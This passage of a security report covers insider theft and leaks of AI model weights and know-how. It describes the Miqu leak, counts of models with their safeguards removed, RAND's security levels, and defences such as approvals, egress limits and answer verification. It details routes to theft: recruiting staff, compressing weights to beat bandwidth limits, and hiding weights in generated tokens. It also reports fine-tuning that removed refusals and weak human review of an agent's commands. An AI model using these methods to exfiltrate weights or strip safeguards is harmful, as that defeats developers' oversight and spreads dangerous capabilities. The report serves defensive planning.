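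The second leak came from a customer. The French company Mistral had given an early model to a few businesses, and around 28 January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name Miqu, according to Gao (2024), in *[Miqu-1–70b] Where does Miqu come from?* The Decoder reports that a link appeared on 4chan the same day, and that users who tested the model found it equalled or beat Mistral's best open model in most tests. VentureBeat reported that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, publicly confirmed within days that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it.

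In a statement reprinted by Dataconomy (2024), Mensch describes the file as a compressed and watermarked copy of an old model that Mistral had distributed "quite openly". A watermark is a hidden mark that can identify a copy, so it may have helped Mistral trace the leak. Tracing a leak lets a company drop the customer who leaked the model and might deter others from leaking.

In both cases the developer had given outsiders the weights, not just an interface to the model. Bengio and colleagues list staged release, giving a model to progressively larger groups, as a way to find problems before everyone has it. But if the early groups receive the weights, a single recipient can end a stage by making them public, as happened a week into LLaMA's first stage.

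### How people altered public models

A leaker doesn't need to know how to remove a model's safeguards, because other people will do it. For *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) searched Hugging Face for language models whose names or descriptions suggested that someone had weakened their safeguards. By September 2025 there were 8,608 such repositories (pages that usually hold one model each), with 43.1 million recorded downloads in total.

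That is a small part of a site with over two million models, where one ordinary model alone had 38.4 million downloads. Downloads overstate the number of users, since a person who rents a new machine may have to download the model again. But the total leaves out 837 repositories with no download figures and every copy shared elsewhere. The search terms included "roleplay", so the count probably contains some models whose safeguards nobody had tried to remove.

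Sokhansanj also gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 of the altered models and five unaltered ones. On average, the altered models complied with 80.0% of the requests and the unaltered models with 19.2%. Altered models with 14 billion weights sometimes complied as often as models with 70 billion. The test measured how often the models complied, so it provides little evidence of how useful the answers would have been to a criminal.

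A newer count, *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026), found 3,471 altered models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026, excluding repackaged copies. About 89 appeared each month until November 2025, when a new tool automated most of the work of altering a model. The rate then rose to about 338 a month, and the last four and a half months of the count account for more than two-fifths of the total.

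Two other counts use different definitions. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (Michigan Public, 2026) reports a tenfold rise since 2024 in models altered by one common method. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) used software trained on a small set of known examples to find others.

| Source | Date of count | What was counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
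| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Repositories, including repackaged copies | 8,608 |
| Lin and colleagues | 2025 | Models that software judged to lack safeguards | About 11,000 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Altered originals | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Repackaged copies of altered models | 8,164 |
| Michigan Public | May 2026 | Models altered by one common method | Over 6,000 |

The repackaged copies make these models hard to suppress. One account that had published 936 of the copies, 11% of the total, is no longer on Hugging Face, but 10a Labs reports that copies of those files survive elsewhere. Three accounts made 52% of all the copies, so a hosting site could at least slow the spread by acting against a few accounts.

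Some users clearly mean harm. 10a Labs found 1,643 programs on GitHub that use altered models, and classed 25% of them as explicitly malicious because their purpose was hacking, fraud or something similar. The rest could serve good or bad ends. An AI model made these judgements without human checks, so the percentage is rough. New programs rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to at least 140 a month in late 2025. The rise began before the automated tool existed, when altered models were becoming easier to install. This suggests that the difficulty of installing them had been the main obstacle.

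A leaked frontier model would be harder to run at home. Of the models 10a Labs counted, 41% have between 3 and 8 billion weights and fit on a home computer. A model with a trillion weights takes about 500 gigabytes even when compressed to four bits per weight, which is about eight times the memory of the laptop that ran LLaMA. Hobbyists would adopt it more slowly than they adopted LLaMA, but a criminal group or a government could rent the machines needed to run it.

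These counts leave out anyone who alters a model without telling anyone, and they weren't designed to detect a loss of control. They do suggest that strangers would very likely remove the refusals from any leaked model worth having, whatever the leaker intended.

### How far open models trail closed ones

How much a leak adds depends on what people can already download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took open models' scores on a general index and looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached each one. On 3 December, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's gap had been 64 days when its weights came out in November. The gap grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model.

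This gap doesn't seem to be closing. Epoch AI put the average at three months in 2025, and at four months for the models it tracked from January to May 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a gap of about 4.4 months, measured by the length of task a model can complete without help.

Open models have been further behind in cybersecurity. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated a gap of four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Epoch AI's October figure was six to seven months. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the gap has broadly held. Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks, and its weights became public just under five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5.

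When a field is moving quickly, a model that is only a few months behind can still be much less capable. Kimi K3, an earlier model, was 95 days behind on Raschka's index at its release. But when NIST, the US standards agency, tested it on a simulated 32-step attack, it reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5.

### What one leak would add

Anthropic's Mythos Preview gives a rough idea of how long a head start an insider could gain by stealing an unreleased model. Anthropic describes it as the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own, and staff had it from 24 February 2026. By 17 September, people could download GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as having strong abilities of the same kind. Someone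 who copied Mythos Preview on its first day of internal use would have been about 205 days ahead of the public.

That figure could be too low, because abilities can be similar without being equal. Fasano and colleagues also work for Anthropic, which competes with open models and has a commercial reason to stress their dangers. In their tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against the safeguarded Claude models.

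Seven months can matter a great deal to defenders who need time to prepare. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations, which used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. If an insider had published the weights in February, attackers could have searched for the same flaws from the start. AISI likewise treats the gap between open and closed models as preparation time for defenders.

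The longer the gap between a leak and open models catching up, the more risk the leak adds. Suppose that once the public has some dangerous ability, there is a 1% chance each month that someone uses it to cause a catastrophe. A leak six months before open models catch up then adds about 6 percentage points of risk, and a leak three months before adds about 3. A shorter gap reduces the risk from the leak only because open models give everyone the ability sooner, which is itself a risk.

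The calculation assumes that an open model will eventually catch up. It might not if open developers filter dangerous material from their training data or decide not to release a particular model. A leak could then give the public an ability it would otherwise never have had. Biology is the obvious candidate, given Anthropic's concerns about Mythos 5 without its safeguards. The gaps measured in cybersecurity don't show that open models will catch up in biology, and AISI warns against applying its results to other abilities.

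The most relevant ability for someone who wants to set a model loose is probably working for long periods without supervision. Mozilla estimates that open models match closed ones on this after about four months. Stopping an insider therefore only delays when a stranger could try the same thing with a downloaded model. The delay is valuable mainly if developers and governments use it to improve their defences.

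A leak would also weaken the safeguards on the original model. Bengio and colleagues note that attackers may be able to study an open model to find flaws in similar closed ones, because nobody is monitoring their experiments. An exact copy would be even more useful, since attackers could test it until they found a way past the refusals, then use the same method on the developer's public service.

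A single leak can matter even if the model is only slightly better than what people already have. Bengio and colleagues call the added risk "marginal risk" and warn that small increases add up. If each of ten successive releases or leaks raised the total risk by 5%, the total would end up 63% higher.

### The case for open weights

Publishing a model's weights solves the insider problem for that model in one sense, because an insider can no longer leak them. Security engineers generally prefer systems that stay safe even when attackers know how they work, and a safeguard that depends on keeping a file secret does not meet that standard.

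Once a model's weights are public, protection against misuse has to come from outside the model. An encryption method can be public because its users keep their keys secret, but a published model has no equivalent of a key, and a determined person can remove even hardened safeguards. Outside protections include patched software, offline backups and laboratories that screen orders for dangerous DNA. These measures don't depend on secrecy and would help against stolen models as well as open ones. However, Bengio and colleagues caution that there is little evidence on how well they work against AI.

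Open weights are also very useful for safety research. Outsiders could not have run most of the experiments on removing and hardening safeguards without them, and AISI says some of its work depends on them. An outside researcher with the weights can test a developer's claims without asking permission. A closed developer can grant similar access under supervision, but it chooses who gets it.

The economic case is strong too. Mozilla, which campaigns for open technology, reports that in September 2026 the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on a general index and cost 60% as much. In AISI's tests, a long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model got less far. Low prices help criminals as well as hospital security teams. But many valuable uses don't require a model close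 to the frontier. Mozilla's examples include speech models for Māori and an app that lets East African farmers diagnose cassava disease without a phone signal. It is hard to see a safety argument against publishing models for uses like these, whatever one thinks about publishing the most dangerous models.

People disagree about whether openness helps defenders more than attackers. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic, Papadatos, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Papadatos seems right about hospitals. Delangue's argument works better for companies like Hugging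 Face, whose engineers can start using a new model during an attack.

None of this gives an insider much reason to leak. If open models are only a few months behind, a leak does less harm but also less good, because researchers and small companies will soon get most of the benefits from a developer that had the chance to test its model before release. The exception is again a model with an ability that no open model has, but the people who most want that ability may be the ones who should not have it.

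### Where export controls can reach

Governments can also require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad or shares it with foreigners. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that these export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights, but only if governments apply them at the right points, because the developer loses control of the weights once they are published.

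A licensing rule works only if someone can be made to follow it. Before model weights are published, that is the developer, which holds the files and can obey an order. In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the US Commerce Department told the company that it needed a licence to export either model to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers worldwide. The order was very effective, but it cut off Americans as well as foreigners. It also illustrates one attraction of open weights, since nobody could have switched off a copy on a customer's own machine.

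After a model's weights are published, a government can still restrict the chips that run large models at scale, or pressure hosting sites and cloud companies. These measures would affect a trillion-weight model far more than one that fits on a laptop.

American export controls have another gap, because several of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies. The US government can limit the chips those companies buy, but they don't need an American licence to publish their own weights.

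An insider's leak would bypass the licensing system. Export law can increase the punishment for sending weights abroad, which may deter someone who hopes to sell them and keep a career, but only the developer is in a position to stop the upload.

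## Expert assessments of how insiders could obtain weights and code

Whether a developer could stop an insider from taking its weights depends on its security and on who is helping the insider. Too few thefts have been confirmed to estimate the odds from past cases, so the main assessments rely on expert opinion. Most use the five security levels from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, which a second RAND report, published in July 2026, extends to know-how.

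### How RAND built its scale

RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, eight of them in information security. Six worked on security for governments, six came from the wider security industry, and four were independent AI experts who had worked at leading developers. Only two specialised in insider threats.

From the interviews and published records of past attacks, the researchers compiled 38 ways of getting at a model's weights, which they call attack vectors. A vector qualified if they found a real case of it, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it was new but likely, or if several experts testified to cases that were not public. The vectors fall into nine categories:

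- running unauthorised code
- misusing other people's credentials, such as passwords
- undermining the system that controls access
- going around that system
- exploiting weaknesses specific to AI
- gaining access to data or networks by less obvious means, such as eavesdropping
- getting physical access to machines
- compromising suppliers
- recruiting, pressuring or planting people, which RAND calls human intelligence

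RAND sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind an operation, and defined a security level to match each class.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Upper limit of a typical operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider with far fewer resources but good access |
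| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion |

At none of the levels is a system certain to stop attackers. A system at SL3 "can likely" stop the attackers listed for that level, while for SL5 RAND requires only a plausible claim that the system would stop most of the attackers listed for SL5.

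### Where an insider falls on the scale

Under RAND's security levels (SLs), a lone insider belongs at SL3. SL2 leaves insiders out, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. An insider who works for a state belongs at SL4 or SL5, because the levels depend on the resources behind the operation. Two employees with the same job and permissions could therefore be two levels apart if an intelligence agency supplies one of them with tools, training and a plan.

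The experts also judged how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each vector against an average technology company with only basic security. RAND expressed the results as scores from 1 to 5, each standing for a range of probabilities. For the main human intelligence vectors, the ranges are:

| Vector | Criminal groups and insiders | Leading state agencies | Top-priority state operations |
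|---|---|---|---|
| Bribing or persuading an employee | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Extorting an employee | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Placing an agent as a new employee | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |
| Gaining leverage over the company, for example as an investor | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |

Each figure is the chance of completing one useful step, which may not be enough to get the weights. A theft that took three independent steps, each with a 70% chance of success, would have a 34% chance of succeeding. But an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, which falls in RAND's lowest range, five independent attempts have a 41% chance of at least one success.

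The figures provide little information about an employee who acts alone. For each vector, RAND scored the most capable attacker in the class, so the figures in the first column are mostly for a criminal group trying to recruit someone. An employee who has already decided to take the weights doesn't need to be recruited, and RAND doesn't estimate that person's chance of success.

An insider can also be a state's agent without knowing it. RAND points out that a recruiter can pretend to represent anyone and can adapt the story to the employee's ideals. For instance, a recruiter might tell someone who thinks AI progress should slow down that a leak would help slow it. The employee would believe they were acting on conscience, while a foreign government provided the help and received the file. A company that prepares only for lone insiders may therefore face a more capable opponent than it expects.

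### How reliable the ratings are

Asking experts was sensible because many state operations stay secret for years, so a count of known attacks would underestimate them. RAND disregarded experts who called an attack infeasible despite documented cases of it. The experts agreed more about weaker attackers than about states, and generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

The percentages are less reliable than the ranking. The researchers set them by judging where expert opinion was centred, not by averaging, because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors. In later rounds they saw draft scores before giving their views, which may have pulled their answers towards the draft. Their opinions on human intelligence also varied widely.

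The experts disagreed about remedies too. Some thought weights could not be secure unless a company cut the number of people who could access them to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. A few believed the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others believed nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

RAND assessed only the theft of weights, which is a more important limit for the insider question. It deliberately left out tampering with a model and misuse through legitimate access. A company could therefore meet SL3 in full and still be vulnerable to an employee who runs an unrestricted model at work or loosens a classifier's settings.

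The ratings also date from 2024, and RAND warned that some could change quickly. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay written after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, the time between discovering a software flaw and confirming a way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours. Attackers who once needed a specialist for this work may now be able to use a capable model instead.

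This matters especially for insiders because RAND's third class combines criminal groups, which have skill but no access, with insiders, who have access but usually much less skill. An insider with a strong AI model could have both skill and access. That person would still lack a state's legal cover and decades of preparation, but might be harder to stop than either kind of attacker SL3 was designed for. Defenders have the same models and usually more computing power, so the change doesn't simply favour the attacker. But nobody has published new scores for weights that take this change into account.

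### Why know-how is harder to guard

For the 2026 report on algorithmic insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts around a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. They list 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories, and they count 38 as carried over from the earlier report. Five of the six new ones concern what former employees remember, what current employees let slip in conversation, and what someone can see or record. The sixth is poisoning training data so that a model later leaks secrets. About ten weeks after the report came out, OpenAI found the hidden recorder in its conference room, an example of what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call internal surveillance.

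A developer can keep weights on a few servers and watch for large transfers. These measures protect source code much less because it is far smaller. A program of 50,000 lines takes up about two megabytes, roughly 1/500,000 the size of a one-terabyte weight file. A limit on outgoing data that would make stealing the weights take months would let the code out in seconds.

Some of the most valuable ideas are even smaller. Experts at the workshop said that the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, was compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. An employee can take such an idea without copying anything. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect.

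Know-how is also widely shared because people need it to do their jobs. A single training recipe may exist as code, in internal documents and in its developers' memories, and each form needs different protection. Laptops, chat messages and abandoned experiments may contain more copies. An AI coding assistant with access to all of a company's code could reveal parts of it to an employee who has no permission to open those files. Employees also leave for other companies, sometimes without realising that what they remember is a trade secret.

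Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore propose five levels of protection for know-how, ISL1 to ISL5, which match the same five classes of attacker and build on the measures for weights. Their main principle is compartmentalisation, or dividing secrets so that few people know all of them. It starts as an informal habit at ISL2. ISL3, the first level designed to stop insiders, adds formal compartments that software enforces. At ISL4, even an agent placed in the company by a state should be able to reach only one area of research, though the agent would still be hard to detect. ISL5 would ban remote work on protected research and might require some staff to live on site.

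Compartmentalizing code hinders work more than restricting access to weights does. Most staff can use a model without being able to copy it, but researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different teams, which compartments restrict. The experts mostly agreed on how burdensome the higher security levels would be but disagreed about whether the extra security was worth it.

The ratings behind these levels are weaker evidence than the 2024 scores. Experts marked each attack as feasible or not, and the researchers converted the combined answers to a five-point scale. A high score may mean that most experts thought an attack possible, even if none thought it likely to succeed. Only one participant listed AI research as an area of expertise. The conclusion that people are the main weakness still seems sound, because it follows from where know-how is kept and doesn't depend on the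 exact scores.

### A slower second route

Even if a developer secures its weights, others can still gain its advantage by stealing its know-how, though more slowly because they must still train a model. For a lone insider, training a model is much harder than stealing the know-how.

Stealing a leading developer's newer training methods could save a well-funded rival billions of dollars. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, the computing needed halves three times in two years, falling to one-eighth. Suppose a leading developer can train its next model for $800 million, roughly the cost of the most expensive runs today. A rival using methods two years out of date would need about $6.4 billion to match it. Stealing the newer methods would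 save the rival about $5.6 billion, but it would still have to spend $800 million on training.

An insider could sell or give the know-how to such a rival. If the rival took fewer precautions, this could hasten a loss of control, though it would take months or years. The developer would have some time to find out and respond, which it might not have if the weights were stolen.

Methods for improving a finished model, such as fine-tuning techniques and software that helps it work through long tasks, often take little computing power to apply. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that small teams or individuals could use them to strengthen publicly available models. Open-weight models are only a few months behind the frontier, so an insider who left with a few such techniques might come close to a leading model's performance without stealing the model. Nobody has published a measurement of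 how much of the gap stolen techniques would close.

The two kinds of theft also overlap, since stolen weights can reveal some of the methods that produced them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a company might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its know-how at level 2 if it judges the weights to be the more likely target. That seems a fair priority for preventing one person from releasing a dangerous model, but it is a poor one for a developer that relies on a long technical lead to give it time for safety work.

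### Where developers stand

No public audit has rated a leading developer on RAND's scale, so the available estimates come from outsiders with limited information. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at roughly SL3 but gives little basis for the figure. It mentions that Anthropic has adopted at least one SL4 measure and made progress towards another, which would support a slightly higher rating, but it also describes the company's security lapses in early 2026 as evidence of a low baseline.

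Both judgements could be right, because a company may guard its weights much better than its other systems. An unauthorised group used an outside contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview that spring, but Anthropic said nobody had taken model weights. Even so, a list of security measures is weaker evidence than a record of stopping people. SL3 is defined as security that should probably stop an insider from stealing weights, but nobody outside these companies has shown that it would.

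Others are more sceptical. xAI has said that its security is sufficient to prevent a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical information about its models. The forum post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* calls this very implausible and notes that xAI gave no justification. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a former member of Anthropic's security team argues that the industry is falling short. This is one person's view, though the speaker had seen one company's defences from the inside.

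Know-how probably has weaker protection than weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues label ISL1 "current best practice" in a scenario about an imaginary company, where any employee who can log in can read any team's research. Elsewhere they suggest that many developers may already have the ISL2 measures too. If these assessments and the SL3 estimate for weights are right, protection for know-how is one or two levels behind protection for weights, and below the first level designed to stop insiders.

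All these estimates depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose. RAND's interviews had the same limit, because the people who knew most about the companies' security were their own staff. Companies have good reasons to keep the details of their defences secret, but this makes it hard for outsiders to check whether those defences are as strong as the companies say.

### Plans for SL5

In none of these assessments has any developer reached SL5. RAND wrote in 2024 that "Achieving SL5 is currently not possible", partly because some of the necessary equipment did not exist. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that brings together AI companies, security specialists and government representatives, says on its web page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that current best practice still falls short.

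In March 2026, the project published a first draft of its requirements, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The goal is to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029, so that a company could switch to it within six months of deciding to. The draft concentrates on work that takes years, such as constructing secure buildings and developing new safety features for chips. Unlike the two RAND reports, it covers tampering and sabotage as well as theft. It also counts misaligned AI models as a form of insider threat, but has no measures specific to them yet.

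SL5 security may come too late for its main purpose. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a company whose AI is close to doing all of its AI research. They cite OpenAI, which expects automated researchers by 2028, and Anthropic's chief executive, who has said that AI might be only one or two years from building its own successor. The SL5 Task Force thinks that, without a change of course, automated research will probably arrive before SL5 security does.

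In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national programme to speed up work on SL5, with personnel security as one of its five areas. The case for government help is strong, since a company acting alone would bear the cost while less careful rivals moved ahead. For this reason, the post that criticised xAI argues that even a safety-focused company shouldn't adopt SL5 by itself, although only SL5 would give real assurance.

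Government help may matter most for vetting staff, because a company can interview a candidate's references but cannot search intelligence files for signs that a foreign agency trained the candidate years earlier. The draft standard sorts employees into five tiers, with deeper background checks and closer monitoring for those with access to the most sensitive systems. Thiergart and colleagues describe this system as the closest a private company can come to government security clearance, but leave open whether it is enough.

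## Security measures against a lone insider and how they have been tested

Developers can make a lone insider's task harder long before they reach SL5. Most available measures aim to stop copying, the one action a developer can't reverse. Some also stop an insider from altering a model or the code around it, but very few stop an employee from misusing a model they already have permission to run. Researchers have tested limits on outgoing data and checks on a model's answers in some detail, but for most other measures, companies say only that they have them.

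### Fewer people, for less time

The simplest measure is to give fewer people access to the weights, so that fewer can copy or alter them. This works only if the company knows where all the copies are. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, said that researchers' laptops sometimes still held weights. The company also has to count outsiders among those with access, because leading developers run their models on other companies' clouds. Anthropic requires its cloud partners to have equivalent controls, including protections against their own insiders.

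A company can also replace permanent access with time-limited permissions. An engineer asks for access when a task requires it, and the permission then expires. Suppose 50 engineers have permanent access, so their accounts can reach the weights for a combined 438,000 hours a year. If each engineer needs access for only four hours a week, time limits cut the total by 98%, to 10,400 hours.

Time-limited access protects very well against an outsider who steals a password, but much less well against an engineer inside the company, who can choose when to request access and may need only an hour or two. Its main benefit against the engineer is a record of who asked, when and why. Expiry also removes access from people who have changed teams or are about to leave. Researchers have to wait for approval, but only briefly if software handles the requests. No developer appears to have published a test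 of how often time limits stop an insider.

### A second person's approval

Multi-party authorisation requires a colleague to approve an employee's request. Under the system described in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), an employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time. This mainly prevents copying. A company can also require approval for commands that alter a model or for the use of models without safeguards, but each extension interrupts work more often.

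Mandatory code review applies the same idea to source code. An engineer who wants to loosen a classifier's settings has to get someone else to approve the change before it takes effect. Anthropic requires extra reviews for some changes, has engineers sign their changes cryptographically so that nobody can submit one under someone else's name, and makes particular teams responsible for the most critical code. It says this has not slowed its engineers significantly, partly because Claude helps to review routine changes. Using Claude this way also gives an insider a reason to tamper with it.

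Software can enforce an approval rule by checking for a second signature, but an administrator may be able to turn the check off. A stronger method is to encrypt the weights and split the key between two people. Suppose the key is the digit 7. The software draws a random digit, say 4, gives it to one person, and gives the difference, 3, to the other. Someone who holds only the 4 learns nothing about the key, because the other share could be any digit (sums above 9 wrap around, so 10 counts as 0). Real keys are much longer but can be split on the same principle. An administrator can't override this rule with a setting, because the complete key doesn't exist until both people supply their shares.

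Two people can still collude. Thiergart and colleagues base their SL5 draft on a US government standard that suggests rotating the approvers to make this harder. But an insider who can keep making requests will probably get an accomplice as the approver eventually, so rotation works well only if someone notices an employee who repeatedly makes and abandons requests.

Habit is probably a more common weakness than collusion. If one request in 10,000 is malicious and an approver handles five each working day, they will see a malicious request about once every eight years. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), when staff had to approve commands from Claude Code, the company's programming agent, their review seemed weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task. This was probably because nearly all such reviews turn up nothing malicious. Most users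 had also set the agent to make code changes and run simple commands without approval.

Those were approvals of an AI's commands, and people may take more care when a colleague asks for model weights. But a long run of harmless requests is the likely cause of careless approval in both cases. A company could measure the problem by sending approvers fake malicious requests, as many employers test staff with fake phishing emails. No AI developer appears to have published the results of such a test.

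### Using the weights without reading them

Most research on a model doesn't require opening the weight file. The controls Anthropic planned in October 2024 included research tools that give staff no direct access to the weights (Anthropic, 2026). A researcher can use such a tool to run the model, measure its internal activity or train it on new examples, but receives only the results.

The SL5 draft goes further and proposes "weight enclaves", isolated groups of machines that hold the most sensitive models. Training, fine-tuning and other work that needs the weights take place inside an enclave. Staff send in code and receive outputs, but the machines run only code that the company has tested and signed.

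This arrangement stops an insider from simply copying the file and makes unauthorised alteration harder, but it does much less to prevent alteration through approved tools. A fine-tuning tool that accepts any training data lets a person remove a model's refusals without reading the weights, as researchers did in 2023 through OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service. The tool must therefore also limit who can train a model and what they can do with the result. Misuse is even harder to prevent, because the tool is meant to let people use the model.

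The draft would greatly hinder researchers because it bans interactive coding inside enclaves. They couldn't type a command, look at the result and try again, which is how much AI research is done. To reduce this burden, Thiergart and colleagues would allow fast, unreviewed experiments elsewhere on the isolated network, on machines that don't hold the protected weights. It is unknown whether this would leave researchers productive enough, since the draft is a plan and no developer has reported running a full enclave of this kind.

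### Limits on outgoing data

A limit on outgoing data can make a model's weights slow to steal because they take up so much space. A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, is a one-terabyte file. Copying it out takes about 2.2 hours over a connection that carries one gigabit (an eighth of a gigabyte) per second. If the machines can send out only one gigabyte a day, it takes 1,000 days. By then the model would be long out of date, and the developer would have had nearly three years to notice the theft.

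Unusually among these measures, the limit on outgoing data can work even if nobody detects the theft. It hardly hinders researchers if they rarely need to move large files out. But a thief can compress the file before sending it. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) studied how far a thief could compress a model if the compressed file didn't need to run and the model could be repaired later with a little more training. They reduced a model with 1.5 billion parameters from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15, and after the repair its accuracy on a general knowledge test was only 1.6% lower.

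Brown and colleagues also model detection. If the developer has a probability p of noticing the theft on any given day, a theft lasting T days succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T. The table applies this formula to the one-terabyte model, assuming a limit of one gigabyte a day and a 1% daily chance of detection.

| Compression | Size of the file | Time to leave | Chance that nobody notices in time |
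|---|---|---|---|
| None (8 bits per parameter) | 1,000 GB | 1,000 days | 0.004% |
| 1.15 bits per parameter | 144 GB | 144 days | 24% |
| 0.1 bits per parameter | 12.5 GB | 12.5 days | 88% |

The last row is speculative. It is based on a model with 70 billion parameters whose weights stayed close to their original values when compressed to 0.1 bits each, and Brown and colleagues suggest only that this much compression may be possible. In a test on a model with 7 billion parameters, compression to 1.52 bits followed by a much shorter repair scored 48.5% on the knowledge test, compared with 34.0% for a leading conventional method. It is unclear whether a model with that score would be worth stealing. A developer should still set its limit on the assumption that compression will improve, particularly since larger models seemed easier to compress.

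The model's legitimate output is a bigger problem. A limit of one gigabyte a day allows 500,000 messages of two kilobytes each. A service that sends out a terabyte of text a day, or 500 million messages, needs a limit 1,000 times higher, and an insider could then send out the whole model in a day. Images, audio and video take up even more space. Tight limits are therefore most practical for models that only staff use. This is encouraging, because an insider would gain most by taking an unreleased model.

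The SL5 draft suggests ways to keep the traffic small, such as removing a model's written reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave. Special hardware would enforce the limit, so that an intruder who had taken over the software couldn't raise it. According to the draft, the limit works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave. The limit could also make it infeasible to train one model across several sites, since any larger transfer would have to be made on encrypted drives.

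Another approach is to compress the answers. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) shrank a large model's answers to about 3% of their original size by having the model rewrite them concisely before they were compressed. A terabyte of daily text would become about 30 gigabytes, and at that rate the uncompressed one-terabyte model would take at least 33 days to copy out instead of one.

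The same paper describes a more extreme method, in which a small model outside the secure area drafts an answer and the large model inside sends back only yes-or-no replies to ten of the small model's questions about it. On easier tests, this corrected 23–72% of the answers that the small model got wrong and a larger one got right. However, much of the improvement also appeared when the small model answered its own questions, so it came largely from a second pass at the problem. Few paying customers would accept this in place of the large model's answer, but it might be good enough for some internal work.

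Network limits do not stop someone who can reach the machines in person. Brown and colleagues explicitly assume that the thief is not a physical insider who could plug in a portable drive. Locked racks and disabled ports therefore matter as much as network limits. So does the draft's rule that at least two authorised people must always be present in the most secure areas. The encrypted drives are also a weak point, because the people who carry and decrypt them handle the weights outside the network limit.

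### Checking answers for hidden data

Someone who controls the machine that runs a model could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers, because the next token usually has several plausible choices. If a service must send out a lot of text, the developer can check that text for hidden data.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to detect theft of model weights by checking the model's answers. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and software then picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. If the developer records the prompt, the answer and the seed, a second machine with a trusted copy of the model should pick the same tokens when it repeats the process, so any token that differs is suspicious.

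Even machines that no one has tampered with sometimes produce different tokens. Chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them, and this can change the choice when two tokens are nearly tied. In the experiments, rounding left the next token in doubt only about 2% of the time. The checking software estimates how likely rounding is to produce each mismatch and flags the unlikely ones. It also checks whether the token was among the model's top candidates.

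On a model with 30 billion weights, this left less than 0.5% of the information sent available for hiding data, which would slow a one-day theft to over 200 days. The paper reports the false alarm rate inconsistently, as under 1% in its summary and 0.01% in its list of findings. Checking the answers takes less computation than generating them, because the second machine can process all the tokens of an answer at once and needs to check only a random sample of the traffic.

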